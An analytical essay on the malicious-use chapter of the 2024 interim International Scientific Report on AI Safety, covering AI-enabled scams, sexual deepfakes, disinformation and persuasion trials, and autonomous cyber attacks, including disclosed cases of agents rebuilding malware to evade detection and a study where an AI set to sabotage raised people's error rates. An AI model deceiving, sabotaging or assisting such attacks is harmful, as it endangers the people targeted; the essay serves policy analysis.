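# Malicious use risks in the 2024 Interim International Scientific Report on AI Safety

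## What the interim report was and how it weighed evidence

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) reviews research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they could cause, and which technical methods might limit it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chaired the work. The interim version, published on 17 May 2024, had contributions from 75 experts. According to its contributors, it was the first effort to bring together experts nominated by thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations to assess the safety of advanced AI. About six pages of the interim report cover malicious use, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. They discuss fake content that harms individuals, disinformation meant to sway public opinion, cyber attacks, and the abuse of scientific knowledge,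 especially in biology.

### Origin and authors

The report was commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The chair's statement of 2 November, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), announced that the countries present would support a review of "frontier AI", the summit's term for the most advanced models of the day. Britain, as host, had asked Bengio to lead it. He was to summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit. That summit was held in Seoul the following May, so the report took about six months.

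In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio counted 32 nominated experts, who formed an advisory panel, and 26 senior advisers. A group of 16 drafted the report, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center as lead writer. Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, was the scientific lead. The British government's AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat.

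Bengio named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration, but governments had much less control over this report than they have over the IPCC's. Representatives of 195 states approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis et al., *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules that let Bengio choose the writers and make the final decisions on scope and wording. The panel commented on drafts, and a member who still disagreed at the end could have their dissent printed in a footnote or appendix. Bengio's writers therefore made the judgements on malicious use collectively, after hearing the panel. No government had to consent to those judgements or took on any commitment by nominating an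 expert.

In his closing note, Bengio explained that he had deliberately excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. The writers still cited company research freely, and Japan still nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group to the panel. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that much of the most current data on how people use AI systems is proprietary, and that the writers had no way to take in proprietary or classified material. This gap is larger for malicious use than for most subjects, because the firm that runs a chatbot can see a fraudster's account, and an intelligence service may be watching a hacking campaign, long before anything about either reaches a journal. *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government's press release on publication day, promised that the final version would take evidence from industry and civil society.

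### Scope and terms

The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI: Interim Report covers only general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform, or can be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Within that class, it covers systems at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, then the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It excludes narrow AI, which is trained for one task or a few very similar ones. The report attributes this restriction to limited time, and adds that general-purpose AI had progressed fastest and that its risks had been studied less.

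In practice, the evidence often came from models below the threshold. One of the sources on disinformation is a 2023 experiment with GPT-3, a model from 2020, and the source on cloned voices dates from 2019. This matters less when the old model succeeded, because if it could already write text that people thought a human had written, a newer one presumably can too. But an old model's failure is very weak evidence about what its successors can do.

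The writers found biology models harder to classify. They counted a model as general-purpose if it could do many different tasks within one field, such as structural biology, and gave AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as one example. In the pages on malicious use, however, they treated protein-design tools as narrow AI, and they cited the same 2023 paper on protein-generating language models under both labels. Bengio conceded in his closing note that the variety of models makes any subgroup hard to define cleanly, and he promised to draw the boundary in more detail next time.

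The interim report defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm, a definition taken from a Project Management Institute handbook. It does not specify how to combine the two, and it quantifies neither for malicious use, so the four kinds of misuse have no common scale. Scams, for example, are frequent and most do limited damage, while a biological attack may never happen but could kill a great many people. Deciding which is the greater risk requires assumptions that the report does not supply.

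The Interim Report distinguished malicious use from malfunctions, which cause harm nobody intended, and from systemic risks such as job losses or the concentration of the market in a few firms. Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over money, passwords or access, and an everyday example is a fake email from a bank. It falls under two of the four kinds of malicious use because the report discussed it both as a form of fraud and as a cyber operation that AI can partly automate.

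Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with existing resources such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a published laboratory protocol gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same protocol with a search engine. Researchers can fairly easily show that a model can provide dangerous information, but to show uplift, they also need a second group of people who attempt the same task without the model.

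### How the writers chose their sources

The government's rules allowed for some sources that had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast, but still required "high-quality" sources. The interim report defines a high-quality source as one that makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature and interprets it accurately, and responds to objections in good faith. The source should also describe its methods, discuss why they were chosen, state their limitations, and have been influential among scientists.

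These are sensible criteria for careful scholarship, but the last one, influence, is hard to apply to recent work. Several of the papers on hacking date from February and March 2024, only two or three months before the interim report appeared, so they had little time to influence other researchers. All four papers cited for the statement that models could carry out basic hacking tasks are listed as preprints, meaning papers posted before peer review. They may still be right, but the report's writers were the first check on some of this work, and they did not record how well individual sources met the six criteria.

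The interim report marks a source with an asterisk in its reference list if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint with at least half of its authors at AI companies. Of the 90 references that first appear in the pages on malicious use, nine have the asterisk. One is a post by the security firm Darktrace on a rise in email attacks. Another source with an asterisk, first cited in an earlier chapter, supplies part of the limited evidence on biological uplift.

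The asterisk is useful but easy to misread. The half-of-authors test applies only to preprints, so a company's paper loses its asterisk once a journal or conference publishes it. OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, for example, has none. A paper without an asterisk is therefore not necessarily independent. The asterisk also does not measure quality, since a company may run a better experiment than a university.

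### How the writers expressed confidence

The interim report expresses its confidence only in words. It gives no probability for any malicious use and does not define how strong "strong evidence" has to be. The executive summary puts misuse in a rough order, from "relatively well-evidenced" misuse, such as scams, to misuse that "some experts believe might occur in the coming years", such as misuse of AI's scientific abilities. The report calls harm to individuals through fake content "relatively well-documented". It calls disinformation "another area of concern", which conveys almost nothing about likelihood. It finds no "substantial evidence" that AI could automate sophisticated tasks in cyber attacks, and no "strong evidence" that current systems posed a biological weapons risk.

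Those last two phrases look alike but rest on different kinds of evidence. Researchers had tested models on hacking tasks, and the models had failed at the longer ones, so the phrase about cyber attacks reports a negative result. In biology, few studies had measured uplift, and none had measured it for practical laboratory work, so the phrase there mostly reflects a lack of research.

The wording on biology also varies within the interim report. The executive summary says there is "no strong evidence". A box of key points at the start of the relevant section goes further, stating that current systems "do not present a clear current threat". The section's closing paragraph is more cautious than either, stating that how much AI adds to what malicious actors can already do "remains unclear". An official who read only the box would be more reassured than one who read to the end. The closing paragraph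 is the easiest of the three to defend, since the interim report describes the evidence as mixed and the studies as few.

The interim report notes at the start of the chapter that evidence suggests some of the malicious uses it describes "may currently not be serious risks at all". It includes them to be comprehensive but does not identify which ones it means, so a use's inclusion does not show that the report considers it a serious risk.

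The interim report gave no probabilities, which was probably not a mistake given the six months available. The contributors explained that their disagreements often came from different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work. Anyone estimating the probability of, say, AI-assisted biological attacks would have had to assume an answer to each of those questions. But without probabilities, the report's judgements are hard to score afterwards. "No strong evidence" describes the state of research in May 2024, and later events can make it out of date without showing that it was wrong when it was written.

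### Criticism at the time, and the later editions

Bengio was satisfied with how the writers had weighed the evidence given the time available, but he expected the next report to cover more of the literature and, in some cases, to be more open about how far a study's methods make its findings convincing. The pages on malicious use support his point about openness. They cite both a randomised trial of AI persuasion and the Darktrace post only by number, so apart from the asterisk, a reader has to look up each source to learn what kind of evidence it is.

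Only one panel member recorded a disagreement. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee, objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He granted that the report described the future of AI as open, but worried that readers would still think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then give the findings less attention. He also asked for fuller coverage of AI's effects on education, democracy and the supply of information, and called the absence of human-rights assessments a significant omission.

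Seoighe did not dispute any particular finding on malicious use, and the objection to tone fits those pages poorly because they often conclude that evidence is lacking. The objection applies better to the report's overall design. Pouget and colleagues, who quoted the dissent a few months later, traced the problem to a remit that covered only risks, although many governments care as much or more about benefits. They also noted that most of the countries involved were rich. They still called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks. One of their co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write it.

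Two full editions have followed. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. It had 96 contributing experts, and this time AI companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in February 2026 with more than 100 experts. It focused more narrowly on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out subjects such as bias and copyright but keeping all four kinds of malicious use.

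## Fake content used for fraud, sexual abuse and political persuasion

### Fraud and impersonation

The interim report describes how language models can increase both the volume and the quality of scams. A model can draft scam messages faster than a person can, tailor each one to its target, and fix clumsy language that spam filters might otherwise catch. The standard example is phishing, the use of fake messages to get people's passwords. Criminals can also use voice cloning to pose as a relative or a boss over the phone. The software analyses the pitch, tone and other features of someone's voice and produces new speech in it. Chatbots can also hold the opening conversations of a scam with many people at once, so that the fraudster deals only with those who look likely to pay.

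The interim report called this class of harm "relatively well-documented". Its existence was, but the report had almost nothing on its frequency. The only growth figure it cited was a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" between January and February 2023, in a sample of email accounts. The figure came from Darktrace, which sells protection against such attacks (hence the asterisk on the reference). The report linked the rise to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022, based only on the timing. A jump over two months in one vendor's sample could have other causes, and the figure doesn't show that a model wrote any of the emails. The report also claimed that fraud with deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people) was growing globally, but it cited two journal articles on deepfake trends and gave no numbers.

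Cases of fraud using fake content have since accumulated. Bengio and colleagues cite executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Bengio's 2025 report found that reliable statistics on how often such fraud occurs were still lacking, and a year later most of the evidence still came from databases of reported incidents. These databases grow when journalists pay more attention as well as when crime rises, and they miss victims who keep quiet out of embarrassment.

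Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a detailed example of automated conversation with victims. It describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Anthropic's model Claude talked to at least 25,000 people and produced roughly 2.36 million messages. Users paid for further messages with in-app coins. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to hired workers, who handled the live video calls that the model could not. When some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model stayed in character. The case is good evidence that the method works at scale, but poor evidence of how common it is, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable. Anthropic gave no estimate of the money lost.

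### Sexual images without consent

Perpetrators can use image models to make pornography of a real person from just a photograph. The interim report mentions blackmail, the abuse of former partners and sexual material depicting children. It cites three papers but gives no figures from them, even though one of them had the best number available.

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry et al., 2024) reports a survey of 16,693 adults, with at least 1,600 in each of ten countries: Australia, South Korea, the United States, Mexico and six in Europe. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey online in May and June 2023, using quotas to make each national sample representative. Of respondents, 2.2% reported being victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% admitted to perpetrating it. The true victimization rate could be higher, since people often do not know that such images of them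 exist. It could also be lower, because a few careless answers can greatly inflate a rate near 2%, although YouGov screened for them.

Umbach and colleagues concluded that specific laws do not adequately deter abuse, because respondents in countries with such laws also reported it. A single survey cannot establish that, because nobody knows how much abuse there would have been without the laws. According to a summary by Culture Reframed, an advocacy group, men were more likely than women to report being victims, and also more likely to report being perpetrators. This pattern is unexpected, since Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that the vast majority of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, explicitly target women.

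Fake images are still a small part of image-based sexual abuse. Almost a quarter of the respondents in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), another multinational study, had experienced some form of this abuse. Threats to share intimate images were the most common form, and digitally altered images were the least common. The share of fakes may have grown since then. Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse*, wrote that such abuse has soared now that realistic fakes require minimal technical skill.

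Researchers reported in 2023 that an open dataset used to train popular image generators contained hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. Schools have since reported pupils using nudify apps on their classmates, but in the 2026 report Bengio and colleagues judged the overall prevalence unclear. For adults, they repeated the 2.2% figure from the 2023 survey, so the report's main international figure is a year older than the interim report. "Relatively well-documented" was a fair description of sexual deepfakes, and fairer than it was of fraud, but the evidence is now dated.

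### Producing false content and tailoring it

The interim report uses "disinformation" to mean false information generated or spread to deceive people. A political disinformation campaign has to produce material, usually tailor it to an audience, distribute it and then change what people think. AI helps a great deal with the early steps and, as far as anyone has measured, rather less with the later ones.

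By 2024, several studies had found that people often could not tell AI-generated text, faces or video from real ones, and generating such content was already extremely cheap. AI-generated content has since become more convincing. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants who had a five-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time.

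The usual technical defence against fake content is a watermark, an invisible signal that software can detect. The interim report said that moderately skilled actors could get round watermarks and that a perfect defence was probably impossible, though watermarks might deter amateurs. The 2026 assessment is similar, but adds the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Visible warnings help only modestly. In one study, labels on AI-generated videos raised participants' accuracy at identifying them from 10.7% to 21.6%.

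The effect of microtargeting, which means fitting a message to a particular person or group, is harder to judge. A model that knows someone's age and politics can do it at almost no cost. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine personal attributes of each participant and had it write political messages to match. On average the messages persuaded no better than a well-made generic one, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. Simchon and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite political advertisements to suit readers' personality traits and found a small gain. The interim report cited both papers and concluded that there was only limited evidence for microtargeting.

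They left a third study out of that passage but described it in the next paragraph. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 Americans debate in writing for about ten minutes on one of 30 propositions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The researchers randomly assigned which side each person argued, whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, and whether the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

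| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with an ordinary human debate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% |
| Human with personal data | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An 81.7% rise in the odds would turn a 50% chance into one of about 65%, so this figure does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81.7% more people.

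The interim report summarised the trial as finding AI "as persuasive as humans". This is wrong for GPT-4 with personal data, which clearly beat the human opponents. It also beat GPT-4 without the data, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.04). For GPT-4 without the data, the summary is defensible but loose, because the interval runs from somewhat worse than a human to much better, and failing to find a difference does not show that the two are equal. The report left out the result for GPT-4 with personal data, which was the one relevant to microtargeting and counted against the report's sceptical conclusion.

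This was only one trial, in a contrived setting. The human debaters had a few minutes to type arguments for a side they might not believe in. When GPT-4 had personal data, people moved towards its view by an average of 0.14 points on the five-point scale. In the other three conditions, people moved slightly away from their opponent's view, perhaps because arguing for a position strengthens belief in it. About three in four of those who faced GPT-4 guessed that it was an AI.

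Later work has not settled whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues report that it added about 3 percentage points in some studies and little or nothing in others, including by far the largest experiment, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with 76,977 participants. On present evidence, the interim report's doubts about microtargeting look reasonable, even though the report did not weigh the strongest contrary result then available.

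Campaigners are trying to use AI for political persuasion. Anthropic shut down an operation that had used Claude to build an election platform aimed at Malaysia. A technology company in Istanbul sold the platform as a service. It combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had reached real communities.

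### Getting it in front of people

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would have predicted that failure. In a 2023 essay cited in the interim report, they argued that the main bottleneck for anyone spreading fake content is distribution. (Narayanan was also a senior adviser to the report.) If they are right, a tool that makes lies easier to write does not help propagandists much.

Hameleers (2024) gave a related reason for doubt, suggesting that "cheapfakes", crude manipulations that need no AI, such as a video at altered speed, might do as much harm as deepfakes. If crude fakes work as well, a campaign gains little from better quality. However, the interim report noted that social media algorithms often favour engaging posts over accurate ones, so platforms may distribute fake content for free.

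Most of the evidence since then favours Kapoor and Narayanan. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, according to Bengio and colleagues, and AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people had shared the output widely. For example, in one of the nine operations in Anthropic's 2026 disclosure, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. More than 250 fake commenters promoted them, but most of the articles drew little observable engagement.

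The operations that did reach people had a broadcaster. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material that a local FM station aired daily, and staff and contractors of Russian state media used it to edit copy for outlets including Sputnik and RT. Because they already had a way to distribute their material, being able to write it more easily was useful to them. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument therefore applies much better to a marketing firm with a thousand fake accounts than to a government with a radio station.

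Even an established outlet could reach only a small audience with a given item. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets echoed the stories, which made them look independently confirmed. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views.

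All these cases come from Anthropic, whose model the operators used, which biases the sample. Anthropic often sees an operation while the operators are still building it and bans them before they reach an audience, so its bans account for some of the low reach. Such disclosures also never include operators who run open-weight models on private hardware.

### Changing minds

The interim report's most striking evidence on whether AI can change the minds of people it reaches came from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who used GPT-4 to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The model argued against each participant's own conspiracy belief over three exchanges. One participant believed that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel of the World Trade Center. The model agreed that it could not, but replied that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, well below the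 temperature of the fire. Across 2,190 participants, belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted at a follow-up two months later. Other accounts report the same result as a drop of roughly 20% relative to participants' initial level of belief.

In a passage about disinformation, the interim report took this as a sign that conversational AI could have a "very powerful persuasive effect". But in the study, GPT-4 was arguing for the truth and had real evidence to offer, including the properties of steel. A model that argues for a falsehood has to invent its evidence or select it misleadingly, and anyone who checks may find out. Patient attention to each person's own reasons also seems to have helped, though, and a model could use the same approach to argue for a falsehood. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of that attention, so it shows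 that AI can shift entrenched beliefs but leaves open whether it can plant false ones.

Other experiments come closer to that question. In one that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, 8,221 people read political propaganda. Articles from real covert campaigns raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and AI-written ones raised it by 21.2. In another, with 1,242 people, conversations with an AI moved answers to trivia questions by 17 points and conversations with humans moved them by 9; the researchers paid for performance and also measured deception. In a smaller study of 108 people, an AI set to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 points. Deceptive AI can influence people in a laboratory, but Bengio and colleagues still list as poorly understood whether it does so as readily as truthful AI.

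AI can shift political opinions by moderate amounts. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), it shifted views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points, with no human persuader for comparison. In a separate study of 25,982 people, short texts by AI shifted views by 9 points and those by humans by 8. Larger models are more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds only about 1.8 points. Training a model on feedback about whether it convinced people raises the effect further, and a campaign with technical staff might find this more practical than waiting for a bigger model.

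These are mostly people's own reports of what they think, collected in settings arranged so that they would pay attention. Outside those settings, people hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong. The interim report acknowledges a lack of evidence on whether large disinformation campaigns work at all, with or without AI. It allows for a "potentially significant impact" from the deepfakes thought to have appeared in several recent elections, but finds little scientific evidence of one. The key points at the start of the section also describe the impact of disinformation campaigns as debated.

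The executive summary leaves out this doubt. Its paragraph on disinformation says only that AI makes false content easier to produce and spread and that watermarks can usually be circumvented, so a minister who read only the summary would not learn that nobody knew how much damage disinformation did. The omission matters more here than it would for fraud, where a victim who has sent money has clearly been harmed. Nearly two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world or more effective than human manipulation.

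If people know that any recording could be fake, a politician caught on tape can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, even if no fake has fooled anybody. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney named this the "liars' dividend" in 2019. The interim report lists it among the dangers of a general loss of trust, but gives no evidence of how often it happens. Watermarks on AI output are little use against it, because forgers can remove them, so the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a recording is genuine. A more promising approach is to have cameras and recorders digitally sign material as they capture it, so that people with genuine recordings have evidence that they are authentic.

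## Cyber attacks

According to the interim report, general-purpose AI could let more people mount serious cyber attacks by lowering the skill needed. It could also let each attacker do more by automating work that used to take a team of experts, such as writing malicious software or searching critical systems for flaws. This part of the report is mostly about breaking into computers through technical flaws, called vulnerabilities, although scam messages are the easiest thing to automate.

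The interim report separately noted that AI used to help write code can introduce unintended vulnerabilities. This is not malicious use, but it gives malicious users more to exploit. The 2025 report cited research from 2022 in which programmers with AI help produced less secure code without realising it, and added that models had improved substantially since then.

### The finding and its wording

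The interim report found "no substantial evidence yet" that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated tasks which "could tip the balance" towards attackers. That sentence combines a claim about what models can do with a claim about who would benefit. Combining them hardly mattered in May 2024, because the report concluded that models lacked the ability. It matters now because models have gained much of that ability, while it is still unclear who benefits.

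The Interim Report varies in how confidently it claims that AI reduces the skill needed for cyber attacks. It states in the key points that AI "could uplift" people's cyber expertise, and in the first paragraph that AI "may" lower the barrier to more sophisticated attacks. Two paragraphs later, it states as fact that AI systems "reduce the cost, technical know-how, and expertise needed" for attacks. That paragraph cites no source, and only a study of uplift could have supported the claim, so the cautious wording in the key points was better.

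### What the tests showed in 2024

The report's most visible evidence on simple tasks is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), in which ten language models tried to hack isolated test sites with 15 vulnerabilities between them. They had a web browser, a command line and six public documents about web security, but were not told what to look for. Each model had five attempts of up to ten minutes at each vulnerability. GPT-4 succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15, and in 42.7% of all its attempts. GPT-3.5 succeeded on one, and the eight open models on none.

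The interim report illustrated this with a diagram in which a "novice hacker" gives a model some textbooks and directs it at a website. No novices took part in the experiment. The researchers chose the documents and wrote a detailed prompt, which they kept private. Without the documents and detailed prompt, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13%. A real novice would have had to do this preparation. However, the report fairly described the target as "highly insecure". When Fang and colleagues tried GPT-4 on about 50 real websites, chosen because they were old and probably neglected, it found a vulnerability in one.

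Fang and colleagues also estimated that GPT-4 cost $9.81 per successful attack, compared with about $80 for a human analyst. They got the first figure by dividing the average cost of a run, $4.19, by the success rate. For the second, they guessed that an analyst needs 20 minutes per check and five checks per site. They presented both figures as rough. GPT-4 would still be cheaper if the estimates were off by a good deal, but only for flaws it can exploit.

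The interim report stated that models appeared unable to carry out multi-step tasks that required longer planning. In one of the three papers it cited, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on hacking exercises as well as on persuasion and other abilities. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

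The other two papers support the statement less well. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 26 puzzles from a student hacking contest, each solved by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. Without human help, GPT-4 solved 12, which would have placed it 135th among 1,176 teams. The average team solved six. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because the researchers ran each puzzle ten times and left out some that did not suit the models, but the result is still odd support for a claim that models lack such skills.

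GPT-4 gave up or returned nothing in 37% of its failed attempts, submitted a wrong flag in 29%, and misused the command line in 25%. These failures seem to reflect a lack of persistence and precision as much as poor planning. Shao and colleagues stopped each attempt after 30 messages or tool uses, so their experiment could not have detected success at a task that needed more steps.

Fang and colleagues recorded successful multi-step attacks. One of GPT-4's attacks on a database took 38 actions, or about 44 including dead ends. The interim report nevertheless cited their paper once for success at simple tasks and once for failure at multi-step ones. It would have been more accurate to say that GPT-4 could carry out dozens of actions in sequence against one website, but that these experiments had not shown it moving through an organisation's whole network.

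### Why planning was the missing ability

In a typical intrusion, the attacker studies the target, finds a way in, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and finally steals or destroys data. According to the 2024 Interim International Scientific Report on AI Safety, models already understood some of the concepts involved but could not carry a plan through all these stages. The report predicted that if models learned to plan, they would find their way around complex systems, exploit vulnerabilities at scale and pursue long strategies without direct human guidance.

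Long sequences of steps are difficult partly because errors compound. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attack, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* to the power *n*. For 32 steps, that chance is about 19% if *p* is 95%, and about 72% if *p* is 99%. In real attacks the odds are better because an attacker can often retry, but the model then has to notice its mistake and recover. With or without retries, a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, so a finding that models cannot manage long tasks may go out of date quickly.

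### What models can do in tests now

The 2025 report already described large gains in finding vulnerabilities. On one set of problems, OpenAI's o1 model detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. Breaking into networks was harder because the attacker usually cannot read the target's code, and the report rated success there as low to moderate.

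A year later, Bengio and colleagues described an AI system that found 77% of the vulnerabilities that competition organisers had planted in real software. Another system placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Models still could not reliably carry out long attacks, because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

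That last judgement was out of date within six months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models on two simulated networks. One test is a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours, and the other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models with the same limit of 10 million tokens (small chunks of text). On average, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best run at any token limit completed 22.

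Newer models then began to complete whole attacks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten. On shorter tasks, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length models could handle was doubling every eight months. It revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and both new models then beat the faster trend. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI observations reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The interim report was therefore broadly right about the models of its time, though it overstated what its sources showed.

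An attacker can get part of the improvement without any skill, by paying for more tokens. When AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, performance rose by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

These simulations leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. AISI starts the model inside a network that nobody is defending. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests published in June, includes defences. The systems tested could alter their attack code to get past some defences, but they left warning signs, varied greatly from run to run and struggled with long sequences of actions after breaking in. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) quotes a March 2026 remark by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which likewise considered attacks by current models noisy and fairly easy to detect.

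The ability to carry out cyber attacks is also spreading beyond the companies that can monitor its use. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, completed a 32-step attack on a company once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models managed it six or seven times. A one-in-ten success rate may be good enough for a criminal, who can try again or move on to another target.

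### What attackers have done

The attackers described in the 2025 report used AI mostly as an assistant. State-sponsored groups used it to translate technical papers, analyse published vulnerabilities and fix errors in their scripts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that an attacker had used AI to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people intervening only for critical decisions. Three months later, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations, but no report of an attack that AI had carried out from start to finish by itself.

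The cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure go further. A Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic's evidence linked to the Russian state, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Suspected members of the extortion collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Chinese-speaking group researching network equipment found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. This last case comes close to the large-scale search for flaws that the interim report expected from models that could plan.

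Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is a French-speaking activist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. But Anthropic did not establish what this person could have done without AI. The Chinese-speaking group were not novices, since it included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The cases are much better evidence that one person can now do the work of a team than that amateurs can now carry out expert attacks.

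Some evidence supports the stronger claim. Anthropic noted that the extortionists often seemed not to understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. It found that the ability to coordinate AI agents, which Anthropic calls "orchestration", now separates high-risk from low-risk users, and that technical skill no longer does. Coordinating agents also takes skill, but perhaps a kind that is easier to acquire.

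In these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious ones. Greater autonomy made attacks cheaper and faster but did not necessarily make each one more harmful.

### Whether attackers have the advantage

Defenders can use most of the same abilities. The interim report cited evidence that AI can greatly cut the time people spend finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and argued that attackers would therefore not inevitably win. AISI has since described a case in which a model found a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user of a computing system reach other users' data. Exploiting it required chaining five steps. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

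Discovering a software flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. The interim report pointed out that organisations take time to install these repairs, called patches, and that attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. The 2025 report gave the example of Heartbleed, a vulnerability that left systems exposed for weeks after a patch was available. Administrators often have good reason to be slow, because a faulty patch can bring down the service it was meant to protect. AI can write a patch faster, but organisations such as hospitals still need to test it on their old equipment.

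The 2025 report expected AI to favour attackers if it automated a kind of attack but not the matching defence, or if attackers had access to advanced AI that many defenders lacked. The second condition seems more likely for hospitals, small firms and operators of electricity substations, which adopt new tools slowly because of cost or safety rules, while attackers can use a tool that fails half the time. A large, well-funded company may become harder to attack, so whether AI favours attackers or defenders may depend on the target.

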